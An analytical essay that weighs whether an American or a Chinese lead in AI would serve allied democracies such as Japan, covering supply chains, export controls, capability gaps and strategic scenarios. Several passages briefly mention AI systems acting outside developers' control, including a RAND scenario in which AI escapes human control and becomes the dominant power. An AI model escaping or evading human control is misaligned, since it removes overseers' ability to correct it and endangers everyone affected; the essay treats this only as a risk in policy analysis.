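# Whether an American or a Chinese lead in AI would serve allied democracies

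## The question and the countries it concerns

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Most other rich democracies rent, buy or download it from one of the two. Many of them, including Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and most members of the European Union, also rely on the United States for part of their defence. Their safety, income and ability to make their own decisions depend partly on which power leads in AI and what it does with its advantage. The question is whether an American lead would serve these countries, and whether a Chinese one would.

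Japan's ministries are an example of this dependence. In May 2026 the country's Digital Agency, which runs much of the state's computing, began opening a generative AI platform named Gennai to all ministries. The agency's slides, *政府内における生成AI「源内」の活用について* (2026), report that it reaches 180,000 officials, more than half of the general civil service. They use it to translate, search statutes and sort public comments. The agency is also adding a tool that drafts answers to parliamentary questions, a job that takes just over seven hours on average, according to The Straits Times' *Japan govt launches large-scale Gen AI pilot programme for civil servants*.

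In March 2026, Gennai's chat answered officials' questions with models from Amazon and Anthropic, both American companies. *Japan Tests Domestic LLMs Against Claude and Amazon Nova* (eWEEK, 2026) reports the same two suppliers in July. The platform runs on the Government Cloud, a group of commercial services that came only from American firms until March 2026, when one Japanese company joined four American ones. *Sakura Internet Formally Selected as "Govt Cloud" Provider* (Jiji Press) gives economic security as the reason. As precautions, the agency keeps data and processing in Japan, and its contracts forbid suppliers to train models on what officials type. But the US Cloud Act can reach data abroad on American-owned servers, as Siyi Liu of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy points out in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026).

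The Japanese government's plans define "AI sovereignty" as autonomy, the ability to swap one supplier for another, and resistance to a cut-off, and they apply that standard to data, computing, models and operations. The agency is now comparing three Japanese models with foreign ones in blind tests on the Japanese-owned cloud. But even domestic models need chips. Noetra, a Japanese venture developing models for robots and factories, plans a computing cluster of about 27,500 processors from the American firm Nvidia. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that Noetra will therefore remain exposed to American jurisdiction.

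### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence, which nobody has built, would be far more capable than people in nearly every field. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks it could arrive within three to five years if models keep improving predictably with size, data and computing power, though he adds that some researchers doubt this (Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*).

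In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allows, according to the text quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. "Super Intelligence" in a White House document can therefore refer to an ordinary chatbot.

An allied democracy is one that relies on the United States for part of its defence, by treaty or by long practice. A middle power is a state with considerable economic or technical strength but no frontier AI industry to match the American or Chinese one. The two groups only partly overlap. Segal's list of middle AI powers includes India, which has no defence treaty with the United States, and the Gulf states, which are not democracies. Some small Baltic allies have a defence treaty but little economic or technical strength. The distinction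 matters because an ally's bargaining power depends on what it produces.

### Who holds the layers of AI

No country holds every layer of the AI stack, which consists of the minerals, energy, chips, data centres, models and applications that AI depends on.

At the bottom, China dominates the refining of rare earths, metals used in the magnets of motors and much other electronic equipment. Even here, China also depends on other countries. It is the largest provider of raw silicon, but Liu reports that Germany and South Korea purified about 69 percent of the silicon China needed. Energy is mostly a domestic matter, and it limits how much computing a country can host.

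Chips are the most international layer. Nvidia and other American companies design the processors that train and run AI, largely with American design software. Factories in Taiwan, mainly TSMC's, make most of the advanced ones. These factories need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the most advanced type. South Korean firms lead in high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to a processor fast enough to keep it busy. Japanese firms supply wafers and specialised chemicals. Copying even one of these specialities is expensive. China has spent $150 billion in part to replicate Dutch lithography, according to the World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* (2026).

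American companies dominate the data centres and the cloud services that rent them out. Brookings expects five of these companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI. The strongest models sold as a service are also American. China's strength is in open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run the models without permission. Other countries, including South Korea, also build models, but South Korea's science ministry counted only eight notable Korean models in 2025, compared with 59 American and 35 Chinese.

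Among AI applications, China is strongest in those that involve machinery. It accounted for 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and has roughly two million in operation, about 4.5 times as many as Japan.

Vice President J.D. Vance said in February 2025 that the United States "possesses all components across the full AI stack". His examples, as quoted in Brookings' *Making the case for a third AI technology stack*, were chip design, algorithms and applications, which are American strengths, but they did not include lithography or memory. His claim holds only if allies' factories and machines count as American. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) are more accurate in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, where they judge the full stack out of reach for almost any country. *Programmable Sovereignty* argues more starkly that two states can pursue the whole stack, while every other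 state lives with a dependence that one of the two can exploit at will. That describes models and cloud services well, but it fits the chip layer poorly, since American companies would soon run short of processors without Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea.

Countries can depend on each other unequally. A Dutch refusal to sell chipmaking machines would hurt American AI over years, as factories failed to expand, whereas an American refusal to provide a model would hurt a Dutch hospital that relied on it the same day. The Netherlands also doesn't fully control its machine sales, because American rules apply to some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies build with American technology.

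### How a supplier's government can end access

Those rules are export controls, under which a government can require a licence before goods, software or technology reach foreigners. The government can grant the licence, refuse it, attach conditions or later reverse its decision. In 2025 the American government imposed a licence requirement on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and later reversed the decision. The American "foreign direct product" rules extend licence requirements to certain goods that never enter the United States, because American technology helped to make them.

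How quickly a refusal takes effect depends on what the user already has. Someone who uses a hosted model has no copy of it. The model's weights, the numbers set by training that make up the model, stay on computers controlled by the developer or a cloud company, and the user sends requests to those computers over a network. The supplier can therefore end access immediately. In June 2026, an American directive led Anthropic to suspend two of its models for all users. Processing requests inside Japan does not change this for Gennai, because the Japanese government does not hold the weights of the Claude models it uses.

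Once users have downloaded a model's weights, they can run it on their own machines without anyone's permission. A government can forbid its companies to publish the next version, but it has no practical way to recall the copies already abroad. This protection against being cut off is limited, because the copies need chips and electricity and fall behind as newer models appear. A ban on chip exports takes effect gradually, since installed chips keep working but replacements stop arriving.

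Brookings recommends that middle powers keep open-weight models as a fallback in case a supplier restricts its proprietary systems. Near-frontier Chinese open-weight models cost very little to obtain. An ally that wants protection against US restrictions may therefore come to rely on Chinese models, though on terms that China cannot easily revoke.

### Four interests of an ally

A lead in AI is one country's advantage over its closest competitor in the capability, supply or use of the technology. Such a lead can help an ally in one respect and harm it in another, so it is useful to consider four interests separately.

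Security means freedom from attack, including cyberattack, and from coercion. Coercion is pressure short of force, such as a threat to withhold chips unless a government makes concessions on trade or territory. It need not come from an enemy. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, another American ally, and South Korea responded by building up its own suppliers.

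AI can add a great deal to the prosperity of a country that did not invent it, provided the country can afford the technology and count on keeping access to it. Segal reports that middle powers hope the spread of AI through their economies will matter at least as much as inventing it. If they are right, the terms of access matter more to them than which country leads. He adds that this hope could fail if AI begins to speed up AI research, because the countries that are behind may then never catch up.

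Self-government is harder to define, because every trading country depends on others for something. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers self-sufficiency in AI impossible for most countries and focuses instead on agency, the capacity to make autonomous choices while remaining interdependent. Brookings similarly distinguishes dependence from subordination. Japan's use of Claude makes it dependent, but it would be subordinate if it had to drop a law to keep the service running, even if its parliament and courts were formally unchanged. A company could also apply such pressure, and Segal names taxation and content moderation as disputes in which a firm might cut off a weaker state.

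The remaining interest is safety from AI accidents, meaning serious harm that nobody intended, such as harm from a system that acts outside its developers' control. Friendship with the leading country does not protect an ally from faults in that country's systems. The ally shares the risk but has little say over how carefully the developers work. The companies acknowledge the danger. Tom's Hardware notes, for example, that Anthropic listed "existential risk to humanity" among the risk factors in the prospectus for its sale of shares.

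These interests can conflict. Relying on the most capable foreign model may raise an ally's productivity the most but also make the ally easier to coerce. If the leading country rushes to stay ahead, it may improve its allies' defences but also raise the risk of an accident.

### Better than the other lead, or good for the ally

Much of the argument over which country to back treats two questions as one. The first is whether an American lead would be better for an ally than a Chinese one. The second is whether an American lead would be better for the ally than a world in which neither country is far ahead.

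Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. If an adviser scores a world without a large lead at 0, an American lead at −2 and a Chinese lead at −10, the American lead is much better than the Chinese one but still leaves the ally worse off than no large lead would. The ally should then want the gap to stay small. If the American lead scores +5 instead, it still ranks above the Chinese lead, but now the ally should help Washington widen the gap. So a list of Beijing's abuses cannot prove that an American lead is good for Canada, nor can a list of Washington's prove that a Chinese lead would be better.

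Supporters of Washington can reasonably reply that an outcome in which neither country has a large lead may not be possible. If China would take a large lead whenever America failed to, an ally can only choose between an American lead and a Chinese one, and comparing the two settles the question. Much of the disagreement is about two questions of fact: how likely this is, and how much any one ally can affect it.

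Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, which covers 25 countries in 2025, found that a median of 37 percent of adults trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, against 27 percent for China. But a median of 48 percent did not trust the United States, and most of the European publics surveyed leaned toward distrust. In a 2026 poll by the consultancy Public First, most of those who distrusted American models were using them anyway, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (2026).

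Even the comparative answer varies by ally. In the Pew survey, only 7 percent of Japanese adults trusted China to regulate AI, while half or more of South Koreans trusted the United States to do so. On general favourability, Business Standard's *Declining relevance*, an editorial on a 2026 international survey, counts only six countries that preferred the United States to China, including Japan, South Korea and Poland. Spain, Italy and Canada showed some of the largest swings towards China. Such polls measure opinions of the two governments, not how either country's lead in AI would affect the people surveyed. They do suggest that the Canadian and Polish governments would begin with different views on the question.

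## What kind of lead, and how large

An AI lead could mean anything from being six months ahead in chatbots to having AI that could disarm every other state. A six-month lead leaves an ally with other suppliers and time to adjust. If the leader could disarm everyone, the ally would stay independent only as long as the leader allowed it. A lasting economic and military advantage and a lead in spreading AI through the economy fall between these extremes. Each kind of lead works differently and faces different obstacles.

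### Decisive strategic advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is one so large that its holder could impose its will on all other states. The usual argument that AI could provide one begins with AI research. Suppose a company's systems become good enough to do most of the work of improving AI. The improved systems do that work faster, so the next improvement comes sooner. A rival that started a few months behind is still working at the old speed while the leader makes what would once have been years of progress. The leader then uses its systems on military problems, such as breaking into an opponent's networks or locating its missile submarines, until it can disable the opponent's forces before they retaliate. It can then stop anyone else from building similar systems.

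In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a Foreign Affairs essay, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) treat a self-reinforcing lead of this sort as the extreme case and do not assume it will happen. Jake Sullivan was the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025. He and Feldman write that if the United States reached superintelligence first, it might have to decide whether to prevent "others" from reaching it. The word "others" also covers allies such as Japan and France.

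An ally's usual protections would lose most of their value in that world. A place in the chip supply chain gives an ally leverage only while the leader needs its cooperation. Britain and France have nuclear weapons, but a system that could neutralise China's larger arsenal could presumably neutralise theirs. The leader might well be generous, but the ally could not force it to be.

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China for American companies, doubts nearly every step of this argument. He points out that the AI race has no finish line and that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. He also thinks software is almost impossible to guard, and cites reports that unauthorised people gained access to Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its cybersecurity capabilities. Even if a country reached superintelligence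 first, he argues, it would have only weeks or months to use its advantage, and doing so would mean launching an untested, all-out strike on a nuclear power.

Nuclear deterrence looks like the strongest of these obstacles. An attacker would need to be nearly certain of disabling every warhead that could reach it, and it could not rehearse the attack. The argument that rivals can copy the leader is weaker because it relies on how quickly they catch up today. If AI research sped up tenfold, a follower that took six months to copy a model would end up with one that was out of date by five years of progress at today's pace.

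The need for factories would also slow the leader down. Software cannot by itself produce chips or interceptor missiles, and a leader that depended on Taiwanese plants and Dutch machines would need either their owners' cooperation or years to replace them. Cyberattack is the worrying exception, since it needs no new factory. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and CNAS expects that states would sometimes fail to find them.

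### A lasting economic and military edge

A country could stay ahead for decades without being able to disarm its rivals. More computing power lets it train better models and run more copies of them, which speeds up engineering, intelligence work and weapons design. Companies that use the models earn more, and the earnings pay for more chips. Rivals keep their nuclear weapons and industries, but they get each new capability later or at greater cost.

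Nuclear deterrence stops the leader from conquering a nuclear-armed rival, but it does not prevent such an edge from forming, and the leader can still withhold a model from an ally's ministries or demand something in return for it. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) describes a strategy in which a great power grants exclusive access in return for natural resources or manufacturing capacity. An ally could refuse and accept slower growth or weaker defences. It could also gain a great deal by agreeing, because an American edge in intelligence and cyberdefence may protect Japan as well as the United States.

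A lead can shrink if rivals copy the technology cheaply or if the leader is slow to use it. Graylin reports that the US military can take more than 12 months to approve a model for its high-security networks, and he cites reports that planners of recent operations against Iran used a 20-month-old model. If those reports are right, a six-month lead in the laboratory would have disappeared long before the planners could benefit from it.

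The United States also needs its allies' help to keep its lead. As Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) note in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a study for the research organisation RAND, the United States does not control the semiconductor supply chain alone, so it cannot keep chips from its adversaries without allied cooperation. This gives the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea much more bargaining power than allies outside the chain, such as Portugal or New Zealand.

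### A lead in spreading AI through the economy

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks governments pay too much attention to who invents the best AI. His argument is about general-purpose technologies, which nearly every industry can use. His example in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* is electricity. Such a technology changes little until ordinary firms adopt it, and they need people with the right training to do so. A country whose schools and universities train many of these people gets productivity gains across its whole economy. If its growth stays higher than its rivals' for long enough, the balance of power shifts.

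In *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, an interview with Wang (2025), Ding says that the countries that took the technological lead in past industrial revolutions were the ones that adopted new technologies across their entire economies, not necessarily the ones that monopolised cutting-edge innovation.

This kind of lead gives a government less to threaten with. The leading country's companies could undersell an ally's manufacturers, and their software could become so embedded in the ally's ports and hospitals that replacing it would take years. But a Korean shipyard can adopt the same tools as a Chinese one. An ally can limit the lead by training its own people and changing how its firms work, if it keeps access to good models. Nuclear weapons have almost no bearing on this contest, but factories matter a great deal because a country that has lost its industry has fewer places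 to use AI.

Experts who agree that diffusion is decisive still disagree about who is ahead. Ding told The Wire China that the United States is better than China at diffusing key technologies. Graylin thinks China is doing better, and points to its industrial robots and to more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models. Neither is conclusive, because people can download a model and never use it, and robots are only one use of AI. Consumer chatbot use suggests that the United States is ahead. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week. Testing Ding's theory would require measuring productivity across the economy, which none of these figures do.

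The theory is also limited in scope. Ding (2023) told the US Senate's intelligence committee that his analysis concerned economic competition and had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. Daniel Drezner, a scholar of international relations, called it "An Apolitical Theory of Great-Power Transitions" in the title of his contribution to *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). For an ally, the politics matters as much as the economics, because the ally needs to know what the richer state will do with its wealth.

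### The gap at the end of 2026

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into an index of model capabilities. By that index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Estimates from late 2026 are close to that average. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the lag at six to seven months, while Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that it may reach nine as export controls and a crackdown on copying take effect. Earlier that year, Graylin estimated a lag of two to three months, which is below Epoch's minimum.

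Percentages make the gap look smaller. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 gives 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, gave around 3 percent in October. The Stanford figure compares two ratings on Arena, a site where people choose between the answers of two models. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the ratings as 1,503 for the best American model in March and 1,464 for the best Chinese one. On the usual scale for such ratings, a difference of 39 points means that people prefer the American answer about 56 percent of the time. The percentage gap means little, because adding 1,000 points to every Arena rating would reduce it to 1.6 percent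 even if the models stayed the same.

The gap users notice between American and Chinese models depends on the task. Bloomberg Businessweek asked seven models to build a website for a fictional coffee shop, and most produced a fully working site. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that the job cost $11.91 with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5. OpenAI's budget model did it for $4.35, so low prices are not unique to Chinese companies. The American lead was clear on harder work. Heffernan reports that a joint American and British assessment found Kimi K3 significantly weaker in cyber capabilities than the newest American models.

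The gap between the United States and China is much larger in resources than in models. In May 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of linked AI processors, and China had 15 percent, a ratio of 5 to 1, according to Segal. For late 2026, 80,000 Hours puts the American advantage in AI computing power at roughly 16 to 1, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Heffernan, who cautions that Chinese government funds complicate the comparison. He also cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest American cloud and internet companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, compared with $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts.

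With sixteen times the computing power, America ought to lead by more than six or seven months. ChinaTalk attributes the smaller gap to "drafting", a cycling term for riding close behind the leader to save effort. Chinese developers train models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), adopt methods that American laboratories have already shown to work, buy similar training material more cheaply, and sometimes benefit from espionage or smuggled chips. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. Drafting therefore removes about half of America's potential lead. Washington could regain some of it by making drafting harder, so allies should not plan on the lead staying at six months.

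China's ability to follow doesn't depend on one company either. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American champions with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers.

For an ally that wants a fallback, the lag of open-weight models matters more than the lag of Chinese models. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months from January 2026, slightly more than the three months Epoch had reported in October 2025. China's average lag is longer, at seven months, even though many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. This is partly because the two averages cover different periods.

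China leads the United States in heavy industry. It is ahead in industrial robots and, according to Graylin, builds more new electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. The United States has better models and far more computing power, but if the contest depends on putting AI into machines, China may already be ahead.

### What a lag in months amounts to

Suppose the length of task a model can handle, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles every four months. Each four months of lag then doubles the ratio between the task lengths the leader's and the follower's models can handle. With a twelve-month lag, the leader's models can do an eight-hour job when the follower's can do a one-hour job. At the present Chinese lag of about six and a half months, the leader's models could handle tasks roughly three times as long.

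These ratios depend heavily on the speed of progress. If AI began to speed up AI research and the doubling time fell to one month, a four-month lag would mean a 16-fold gap. A small lead could therefore conceivably grow into a decisive strategic advantage.

But an eightfold lead in task length need not mean an eightfold lead in power. People can often get an eight-hour job done with a weaker model by splitting it into one-hour pieces and checking how they fit together, though this costs more. The size of the lead also depends on the measure. On Epoch's index, the frontier has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a twelve-month lag is 14 points on that index, compared with a factor of 8 in task length. Neither measure captures military or economic strength.

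The ratio can also understate power, because task length doesn't measure how many copies of a model a country can run. That number depends on computing power, where the American advantage, whether 5 to 1 or 16 to 1, is larger than the factor of roughly 3 in task length that corresponds to the present Chinese lag. Some contests depend only on whether a model can do a particular task. An attacker whose model can find a flaw in a power grid's software has what it needs if the defender's model can't find it, however small the attacker's lead. If both models can find the flaw, the defender may repair it first, and a longer task length adds little.

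### Military and economic paradigms

How a leading country treats its allies depends partly on what it thinks AI is for. AI Frontiers distinguishes a military paradigm, in which AI is valuable mainly for uses such as cyberattack and strategy, from an economic paradigm, in which its value comes from research, growth and production. A government that sees AI as a weapon can withhold its best models, while one that sees it as a source of wealth has to let companies use it and gains if allies buy it.

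If both powers restrict access to their best systems, an ally has to pick a patron, make itself hard to cut off, and prove that it can guard data centres and stop chips from reaching the other side. If both powers mainly want customers, the ally needs only a steady income, which it can earn from useful data, natural resources or a speciality in the supply chain. It might even play one supplier off against the other.

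The hardest case for allies is a mixture of the two, in which the United States restricts its frontier models while China offers slightly weaker ones freely and cheaply. An ally would have to spend money and make political concessions to stay near the frontier, or accept the cheaper Chinese models. If the restricted capabilities later turned out to be vital for defence, an ally that had chosen the Chinese models could be denied access to those capabilities. AI Frontiers described this case in July 2025. The spread of Chinese open-weight models and the American directive of June 2026 that led Anthropic to suspend two models have brought the world somewhat closer to it.

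### The scenarios that matter to allies

Pavel and colleagues built eight scenarios for a world with AGI, drawing on the literature and 26 interviews. They sorted the scenarios by whether several actors develop AGI or one leads, and by who gains power: the United States, its adversaries, neither, or nobody because development halts. They chose the scenarios for their impact and do not present them as forecasts. They scored the outcomes only for the United States, so the consequences for allies in the last column below are inferences from the scenarios' assumptions.

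| Scenario | What happens | What it would mean for an ally |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several countries build AGI; the United States and its allies restrict their rivals' access to chips | It shares in development, and Washington needs its cooperation |
| Cold War 2 | The United States and China reach rough parity and try to lock other countries into their systems | Both powers court it, but the risk of war rises |
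| The Wild Frontier | AGI becomes cheap, and many states, companies and groups run it | No supplier can cut it off, but it faces many more attackers |
| The Corked Bottle | An accident leads to a treaty limiting AGI, which Washington and Beijing both evade | It gains time but cannot easily check what they are doing |
| The New '90s | The US government controls AGI development, and other countries fall more than a year behind | Washington decides whether and when it gets access |
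| Authoritarian Advantage | China leads in applying AGI, while unrest and weak growth make the United States withdraw | It loses American support as Chinese influence grows |
| The AGI Coup | AI systems escape human control and become the dominant power | Friendship with the developer's government does not protect it |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | China fears falling behind permanently and takes radical action, perhaps over Taiwan | It may be drawn into a war that the American lead helped to cause |

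An adviser in Tokyo or Berlin who asks only whether America wins will miss how differently the United States would treat allies in two of the scenarios that empower it. In one, a coalition of democracies leads, and Washington depends on allied markets and chip suppliers. In the other, The New '90s, the United States relies far less on the rest of the world and decides who gets access.

Pavel and colleagues also mention an outcome in which the United States and its adversaries both gain power relative to the rest of the world. They consider it only within the scenarios in which one side gains more, because such gains tend to favour one side. It deserves separate attention from middle powers, which could lose ground to both sides at once.

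The war scenario shows that belief in a decisive lead can be dangerous even if the belief is false. Pavel and colleagues suggest that perceptions of AGI's strategic value, more than its actual capabilities, could drive a conflict. RAND exercises give this some support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive American response. Real governments might be more cautious than people in an exercise.

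Sullivan and Feldman sort their eight worlds by three questions: whether AI will reach superintelligence or progress unevenly and hit limits, whether breakthroughs will be easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier or concentrating on using AI. They wrote for Washington and count keeping American advantages over China as part of success, so an ally has to reassess the worlds based on its own interests.

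In their second world, superintelligence is hard to copy and China is not racing to build it, which gives the United States a unipolar moment. They admit that this would make many other countries uneasy. An ally's position would depend almost entirely on American restraint. In their first world, China does race, and an ally's position would be similar if Washington reached superintelligence first and worse if Beijing did. Their sixth world, without superintelligence, looks comfortable for Washington, which would open its AI systems to partners while keeping critical elements at home. Those partners would get good services but remain dependent on the United States.

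Allies would have the most room to bargain in Sullivan and Feldman's seventh world, where AI hits limits, copying is easy and China races. Neither power could monopolise the technology, and both would compete to supply it. Sullivan and Feldman suggest that Washington might then finance data centres abroad and publish or widely license safe versions of key systems. If superintelligence were possible and all else stayed the same, the result would be the third of their worlds, in which both allies and people who wished to attack them could get the technology.

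The evidence from 2026 is consistent with copying being fairly easy, though it takes some effort. It is less clear whether China is racing. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley. The largest unknown is still whether superintelligence is within reach, which determines whether a six-month American lead is a commercial advantage or the start of something an ally could never reverse.

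## The argument for backing an American lead

If a lead in AI could become irreversible, an ally has reason to choose a side early. The people who take that possibility most seriously tend to advise allies to help the United States gain the lead first. American strategic realism, as the term is used here, is the view that AI will settle the balance of power, so the United States must lead and its allies should back it. Few of its supporters use the name, and they disagree about what the lead is for. Some of their plans would make allies such as Japan and Canada partners in building the technology, while others would make them customers.

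### Five versions of the view

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a dramatic case for an American lead in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In its closing chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, he calls his position "AGI realism" and gives it three tenets: superintelligence is a matter of national security; America must lead, because liberty would not survive if Xi Jinping got AGI first; and the people who build it must "not screw it up", whether through war or by losing control of the systems.

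An earlier chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, compares the stakes to the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition, whose weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent systems to compress a century of military research into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years would be just as decisive. In *IV. The Project* he predicts that the US government will take charge of the leading laboratories by 2027 or 2028, probably through contracts and a joint venture, and he thinks this will be necessary whoever is president. Western countries would pool their scientists and processors, but the largest data centres would be in the United States.

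Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, puts more weight on the allies. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) proposes an "entente" of democracies, an idea he credits to a RAND draft. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* summarises this as a plan under which the members would build AI quickly and keep chips from their rivals. They would then share AI's benefits with states that accepted democratic terms and confront the others with a superior military. In a January 2025 essay on the Chinese company DeepSeek, Amodei wrote that if China couldn't get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the strongest models, at least for a time.

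Anthropic's *2028* (2026) presents this argument through two scenarios. In the first, Washington stops chip smuggling, closes Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign data centres, and deters them from training models on the outputs of American ones. As a result, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, and allies get stronger cyberdefences, faster growth and a part in setting the rules. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind, cheap Chinese data centres spread through poorer markets, and Chinese military hackers gain more access to infrastructure in most countries. Chinese models are now six or seven months behind, which is much closer to the second scenario.

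Unlike Aschenbrenner, Anthropic expects a continuing contest with no end point, in model quality, adoption at home, sales abroad, and political stability while the economy changes.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 argues for an American lead without relying on the prospect of superintelligence. Its first line says that the United States is in a race to achieve "global dominance" in AI, and it aims to win by exporting American chips, models and standards as widely as possible. Transformer quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defining victory as a world that runs on American technology. The plan treats allies mainly as customers, but also as a possible source of restricted technology for China. It proposes tariffs and export rules against partners that sell China what American companies are barred from selling there.

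The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America*, released in December 2025, lists "Flexible Realism" among its principles. It says American policy will be "realistic about what is possible and desirable to seek" and will pursue good relations with other nations without imposing democracy on them. The same paragraph says that Washington will keep pushing "like-minded friends" to uphold shared norms. Read literally, this means leaving autocracies alone and pressing allies, which is almost the reverse of Amodei's plan.

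The strategy also aims for American AI standards to "drive the world forward". It says the United States may share technology with countries that take more responsibility for their region's security and match American export controls. Its chapter on the Western Hemisphere, where Canada lies, says that agreements with the countries most dependent on the United States must give American companies sole-source contracts. The strategy nevertheless rejects global domination as an American goal, five months after the Action Plan claimed dominance in AI. An administration could hold both positions by distinguishing market dominance from political domination, but a country whose ministries run on American models may not find that distinction convincing.

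Allies shouldn't read too much into either document. Chatham House's *Trump's new national security strategy* (2025) points out that these strategies do not constrain the president, and that Trump's first one, in 2017, used the phrase "principled realism" and reads like the work of a different administration.

### The argument in five steps

None of these texts sets out its case to allies formally. Put together, they imply something like this:

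1. Some country will take the lead in advanced AI.
2. That lead will give it great power over other countries.
3. Only the United States or China can be that country.
4. A democracy will use such power better than a one-party state will.
5. So allied democracies should help the United States to lead.

The argument for backing an American lead assumes that some country will lead in AI. This is trivially true if it means that one country will be ahead at any given time, but a lead of a few weeks wouldn't confer much power. The argument therefore depends on one country gaining a large and lasting lead, and the evidence that this will happen is weak while Chinese developers keep copying American methods within months.

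Aschenbrenner argues that parity would not last, even by agreement. He compares AI with the arms control of the 1980s, when each superpower kept thousands of warheads. Those treaties were stable because a side that secretly built a few more would have gained little. If both sides had almost no warheads, or if technology were moving fast, cheating could bring a decisive advantage. He thinks AI is moving that fast, and that if a state broke an agreement and reached superintelligence a few months early, its rivals might never catch up. This reasoning is sound if a lead of a few months would be decisive. If it wouldn't be, a cheat would gain much less and an agreement would be easier to keep.

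**The lead will confer great power.** Aschenbrenner thinks it could defeat even a nuclear deterrent, with tiny drones sabotaging missiles on the ground and robot factories building thousands of interceptors for each missile that survived. Graylin's and CNAS's doubts about a decisive advantage apply here too. The Gulf War is also a generous comparison, since the United States had an even greater technological advantage in Afghanistan but left in 2021 with the Taliban back in power. It was never willing to spend without limit on winning that war.

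An ally doesn't need to settle this dispute, because it is vulnerable to a much smaller lead. A lead too small to intimidate Beijing, which has its own models and weapons, might still intimidate Ottawa. The second premise is therefore more likely to hold for allies than for rivals, which makes the fourth more important.

**Only the United States or China can lead.** This claim is hard to dispute if it refers to countries acting alone. Anthropic calls China the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented laboratories pursuing frontier AI, and the distribution of computing power supports that.

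But the country that hosts the technology need not govern it alone. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* considers an AGI project that several governments, including the American one, would sponsor and oversee. A related proposal, *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, takes as its model Intelsat, which eleven countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites, with the United States as the largest shareholder. Under this proposal, a few other democracies would form a coalition first and then negotiate with Washington. According to the paper, the United States would have to see the project as in its own interest, which may be difficult if it thinks it can win alone. Still, the third premise leaves out the option of an American lead in which allies have formal rights.

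**Aschenbrenner argues that a democracy will use the power better.** He says he does not know what the right values are, so he trusts systems that let people argue, experiment and correct mistakes. A dictator with superintelligence could replace soldiers and police officers with obedient machines, so that no coup or uprising could remove him. Anthropic makes the similar point that repression has always needed large numbers of human enforcers. To restrain American power, Aschenbrenner relies on old institutions, such as courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders. He calls this a Burkean argument, after the conservative thinker Edmund Burke.

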